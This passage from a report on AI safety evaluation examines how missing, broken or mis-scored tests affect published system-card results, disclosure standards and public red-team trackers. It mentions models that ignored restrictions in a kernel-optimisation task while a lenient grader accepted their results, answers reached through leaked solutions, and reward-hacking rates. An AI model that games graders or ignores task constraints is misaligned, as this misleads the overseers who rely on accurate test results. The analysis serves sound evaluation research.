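In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators to specify the scope of what they measure and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". If they adjust the procedure between runs, it advises them to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. All of this information would fit well in a run manifest. However, the document explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its scope.

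Another proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. It covers how they report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer grades a report on each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from leading developers, partly to find out which recommendations companies would struggle to follow. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard came out.

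The same grading could work for red-team coverage. A report might get one point for giving the planned and scored counts with a reason for each loss, half a point for giving only the counts, and none for giving a rate without the counts. Companies could meet this criterion while disclosing very little about their attack prompts.

The law is less specific about counts. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the result is sound for the conditions of the test, which would be hard to argue for a rate that silently omits a planned probe. A result can hardly be reproduced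 without a record of versions and settings.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law doesn't require developers to count planned and scored tests, but the exception gives them a reason to do so. If a company announced that a model had resisted all its tests for weapons-related jailbreaks, but a third of those tests had never run, a manifest from the time would help show whether the company had reasonable grounds for the claim.

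## Published safety results that rested on incomplete tests

The evidence that missing tests have affected published results falls into three grades. A disclosed omission is a set of tests that the publisher says it left out. A later-found fault is a broken or wrongly scored test that the publisher or an outsider discovers after publication. A confirmed silent loss occurs when a red-teaming tool fails to run or score planned tests, its report doesn't show this, and the gap changes a published claim. Disclosed omissions and later-found faults are easy to find, but no confirmed silent loss appears to be on public record.

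Many of the examples come from Anthropic. With each major model, it publishes a long system card that describes the model's abilities and safety tests and often includes a changelog of corrections. A company that published no test counts would supply no examples, so the number of examples from a company is a poor guide to how carefully it tests.

Some of the tests in these cards measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A high score on these tests indicates a greater safety risk, and a missing test can hide a dangerous ability that the model would have shown.

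### Missing hacking challenges

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 hacking exercises in which the solver breaks into software to find a hidden string. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that it had not run one exercise because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same reason for leaving out three. An outside summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Cybench*, reports that the company ran only 35 for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026.

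The last column below counts the missing challenges first as all failures and then as all successes:

| Model | Challenges run | Reported score | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 22 solved each (56.4%) | 55.0% to 57.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% of attempts | 86.0% to 93.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% of attempts | 87.5% to 100% |

These scores informed Anthropic's safety judgements but didn't trigger a rule, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which determines what protections a model needs, sets no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 had catastrophically risky cyber abilities, and one more solved challenge would hardly have changed that conclusion. It concluded that hacking ability had improved meaningfully with Opus 4.6, and added safeguards. The older Opus 4.5 scored 79%. If it ran the same 37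 challenges, its score on all 40 could be at most 80.6%, still below the lowest possible score for Opus 4.6.

The same 2025 card contains a larger omission. Anthropic tested Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each, and disclosed this in a single sentence. It named such network tests among its key indicators of catastrophic risk. Its conclusion about cyber risk covered both models, so for Sonnet 4 it rests on an inference from Opus 4's results. The conclusion is probably right, because Sonnet 4 did no better than Opus 4 in any other hacking category.

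Scores can also change between documents by more than the missing tests explain. The outside summary gives Opus 4.5 a Cybench score of 89%, ten points higher than the score in the Opus 4.6 card. If Anthropic had only dropped two more challenges, going from 37 to 35, the score would have risen to no more than 84%, even if Opus 4.5 had failed both challenges every time. Something else must have changed too, such as the choice of challenges or the software through which the model worked. Both documents call the test Cybench, so a chart of the two scores would appear to show that the same model had improved.

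In a very small subset, each challenge has a large effect on the average score. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, Anthropic reported results on nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of whether models can coordinate a long attack. Claude Mythos 5 solved 47.0% on average and Claude Opus 5 solved 33.7%. Adding two challenges that only Opus 5 could solve would reverse the order.

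### Counts that don't match

The Opus 4.6 card also has a discrepancy that fits none of the three grades. Anthropic describes the challenges in five hacking categories and then gives the number solved in each, but the totals differ:

| Category | Challenges described | Challenges scored | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Exploiting insecure programs | 9 | 7 | 5 |
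| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Networks | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 49 | 45 |

Together, the first four categories are ten challenges short. They include the Cybench results, so the three omitted Cybench challenges could be three of the ten. The card has no explanation for the other seven.

The mismatch between the descriptions and the scores may come from outdated text, although it looks like silent coverage loss. The 2025 card for Opus 4 has the same descriptions with the same numbers, and its scores match them. The network category also has one more scored challenge than its description lists, which lost tests can't explain. Anthropic probably changed the suite and forgot to update the descriptions.

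In the first four categories, Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 44 scored challenges, or 91%. If it had failed all ten unscored challenges, its score would be 40 of 54, or 74%. That is still higher than Opus 4's 29 of 54, or 54%, so the claim that hacking ability has improved would hold even then.

### Programming tasks and a nearby threshold

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from GitHub, and developers mostly use it to advertise their models' ability. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that many published scores cover fewer than 500 problems because some need network access and others depend on software versions that conflict. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its systems. It reports that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but later repaired the faulty ones and used all 500.

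The table shows what these omissions could do to an invented score of 75%:

| Tasks run | Score on those tasks | Missing tasks all failed | Missing tasks all solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 75% | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| 484 | 75% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| 489 | 75% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| 500 | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

A difference of 3.4 points could change the ranking of two closely matched models, but no safety decision depends on it. Counting the missing tasks as failures is also harsh, since a model can't be expected to pass a broken test. Leaving them out is reasonable if the publisher reports how many were omitted.

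Anthropic also uses the hardest tasks in this benchmark, those that would take a person more than an hour, as a safety test. A model reaches the threshold if it solves more than half of them on average. Anthropic aims to have a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, in place or nearly in place by then.

Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 42 "valid" tasks, and the model solved an average of 16.6 (39.5%). By November 2025 the number had grown to 45, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither card explains the increase. Anthropic may have repaired three tasks or changed its selection rule. If Opus 4 had solved all three added tasks, its score would have been 43.6%, still below the threshold.

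Later models came closer to the threshold of 22.5 out of 45 tasks, or 50%. Opus 4.5 solved 21, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. Three extra tasks could have changed the result for Opus 4.6, because solving all of them would have raised its score to 24.24 out of 48, or 50.5%. There is no sign that three such tasks are missing, and passing the threshold would have changed little, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with Level 3 protections anyway.

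The figure of 21.24 is odd because Anthropic defines the threshold as an average over ten trials, and ten complete trials can't produce an average with two decimal places. The most likely explanation is harmless rounding. Anthropic says it runs 30 trials of each autonomy test, which would give 1,350 attempts across 45 tasks. If the model succeeded in 637 of them, its success rate would round to 47.2%, and 47.2% of 45 is 21.24. Reporting the number of trials with the score would have made this guess unnecessary.

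### Broken tests that a safety judgement no longer needed

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a Claude model compare results across all its tests of autonomous research and programming. The comparison revealed failures in grading, validation and the format of submitted answers. Anthropic doesn't say how many trials these affected. It argues that they don't change the overall picture, because it runs 30 trials of each test, checks for failures and usually reports the best score.

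This argument works for scattered faults. Suppose that 3 of 30 trials would reach the best score and that faults destroy 10% of trials at random. The chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. But a formatting fault that affects every trial of a task would lower the best score, and the model would look less capable than it is. The test set-up also affected the best score in one task, where the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation. The model's best speedup was 190 times with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times with an experimental version. Testing with the standard software alone would not have shown that the model could exceed a speedup of 300 times, which Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work.

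Anthropic's other defence is that it no longer used automated tests to rule out the next level of risk, at which a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already passed most of the thresholds. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reports that none thought the model could become such a replacement within three months. Five had initially answered that it could or probably could. Anthropic contacted those five, who had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card describes no similar check on the 11 who had answered no, so a mistake in their answers would have been harder to catch.

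### Omissions that make a model look worse

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Most testers used the API, which returned a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt on to Opus 4.8.

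Vals AI, a testing company, published scores under both treatments. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with answers from Opus 4.8 included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. The difference means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 37.6% of the questions in Fable 5's place, so Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself must have been at least 89%.

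| Treatment of refused questions | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 55.56% |
| Left out | At least 89% |
| Answered by Opus 4.8 | 93.18% |

The first figure is probably more useful to a developer who wants to use the model for biology and whose software has no fallback. Someone who wants to know what the model itself can do should look at the second. Neither would have noticed a problem from Vals AI's overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

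Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers, which made up about 8% of the tasks in its index. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported them separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall, which implies that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of tasks. The organisers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, so the two figures probably measure different things. The ARC Prize Foundation ran none of its verified tests, because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions.

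Anthropic later withdrew the model and re-released it with an additional cybersecurity filter. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on Mercor's software-engineering benchmark, roughly ten points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter, which sends harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8 more often. The score measures the product with its filter, so the drop is not evidence that the underlying model got worse.

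All of these results measure ability rather than safety. The same omission would be serious in a test of dangerous knowledge, because counting refusals as failures would make the underlying model look far less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A test of the public product could legitimately count refusals that way, since the public would face the same filters.

### Corrections to system cards

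The faults that Anthropic has corrected after publication have mostly been small. Several involve BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In February and March 2026 Anthropic rechecked some scores with improved methods for detecting answers that models had reached in unintended ways, for instance by finding leaked solutions. The February check lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The March check lowered the BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 and, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for that model too:

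| Model and test | First score | Corrected score | Newly flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 |

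Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong in the single-agent BrowseComp scores. For Opus 4.6 with several agents, it instead blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 flagged questions, and eight answers were still correct. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so the single-agent correction may be slightly too harsh. That correction was also incomplete because Anthropic checked only the best-scoring configuration, and other results on the same chart could still include leaked answers.

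No safety judgement relied on these scores, and each correction was less than one percentage point. The claim that the models are good at searching the web still holds.

Other corrections concern what Anthropic had tested. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic replaced a chart for ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, because it showed scores on the public questions instead of the semi-private ones. It also corrected the card to say that the training data had included the public test questions as well as the public training questions. The replacement matters because a model may do better on questions it has seen. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. It also removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview because the words had come from Opus 4.6. Mislabelling a model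 is a different fault from missing a test, but both can lead a report to present a result for something the team didn't test.

One fault found later did affect a safety test. Early cards included two versions of the kernel task that restricted which optimisations a model could use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that recent models often ignored the restrictions and that its grader accepted the results. The testing software had contributed by repeatedly encouraging the models to look for further improvements. Anthropic kept only the unrestricted version of the task and published no corrected scores for the two it dropped.

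The fault made models look more capable than they were. The typical scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the restricted versions were above the threshold, but Anthropic still concluded that neither model needed the next level of protection. If some of those scores were too high, that conclusion is better supported. A grader that wrongly rejected good solutions would have been more dangerous, because it would have made models look less capable than they were.

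Outside audits have found much larger errors. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes an error that inflated an attack success rate from 1.2% to 21.7%. Correcting a few answers in a system card changes the result only slightly because each answer is one of many, but a faulty scoring rule can affect every attempt in a suite.

### Gaps in a public tracker

Public trackers compare many models on many benchmarks, and a missing test leaves a gap in the comparison. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful behaviour, had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, "run each new release on them, and publish every result". A reader could easily conclude that every model has been tested on every benchmark.

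The tracker's benchmarks differ in how many of its 78 models they cover. The two on resistance to chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models (69%), while the one on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, covers 20 (26%). The newest reports also differ in how many results they include. The GPT-6.2 Astra report has 16 and the GPT-6.2 Sol report has nine, although both are dated November 17. The Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen reports have eight each.

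Anyone who compares the counts can see these gaps, but the tracker's home page doesn't explain them. Some have an obvious possible cause, such as a benchmark that didn't exist when an older model came out. Others are harder to explain. The summary for Gemini 4 Hydrogen begins with reward hacking, at 18.6%, while those for the other three new models begin with chemical and biological misuse. The tracker probably has no chemical or biological result for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and a hurried reader might take the missing result as a good sign.

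Gaps in the results limit comparisons between models but don't affect the individual rates, because the page ranks each benchmark separately. The model with the lowest reward-hacking rate is the best of the 20 tested, but may not be the best of all 78. Averaging across benchmarks would be riskier, since a model's average could improve if its result on the hardest benchmark were missing.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models for prizes. Its summary of the November 2026 competition ranks 24 models, with break rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt, but the statistics beside the ranking list 26 tested models. "Easiest to break" therefore means the easiest of the 24 ranked models. Gray Swan tests models anonymously in these competitions, so the other two may be unreleased.

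### Why no confirmed silent loss is on record

Several cases come close to being a published safety result that rested on silent coverage loss in a red-teaming tool. In Karuppiah's scan, no prompt reached the target, and the report's headline figures did not show this, but no published claim is known to have used the result. In the original Manacá report, the judge's undisclosed refusals affected a published score, but they occurred in a general conversation benchmark, not a red-teaming tool, and the correction left the averages unchanged.

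The defect that dropped 39 of 43 attacks, also from *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, is probably the closest match to a published safety result that rested on incomplete tests. But the researchers who describe it reran the attacks, so their paper corrects the fault rather than relying on the incomplete results. garak's pull request 1409, which moved old detector settings to new fields, is a weaker match because nobody has connected it with a changed score.

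Confirming a silent loss would require the original plan, the log of the run, the published claim, and a new run that includes the lost tests. Outsiders usually have only the claim. Suppose a company reports an attack success rate of 2.0%, and an outsider repeats the tests and gets 5.8%. A lost probe could explain the difference, but so could a newer version of the tool, a different content filter, or a change to the model. Without the original log, the outsider can't tell which.

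Repeating the tests may not be possible. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether every question ran. Companies also retire old models, after which missed tests can no longer be run on them.

People are also less likely to investigate good results. A team that has just trained a model to resist jailbreaks expects a low attack success rate, and a run with missing tests can produce one. If the team finds the gap before publication, it will probably repeat the tests, and nobody outside will hear about it. If it finds the gap afterwards, it may replace the number with a short note that doesn't give the cause. Disclosure rules that don't require test counts allow this.

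The lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose 20 published safety claims had rested on silent coverage losses, and each had a 5% chance of being discovered. There would be a 36% chance that all 20 were still unknown. If each had a 50% chance of being discovered, that would fall to about one in a million. The real probability of discovery is unknown, but it is probably closer to 5% because plans and logs are mostly private.
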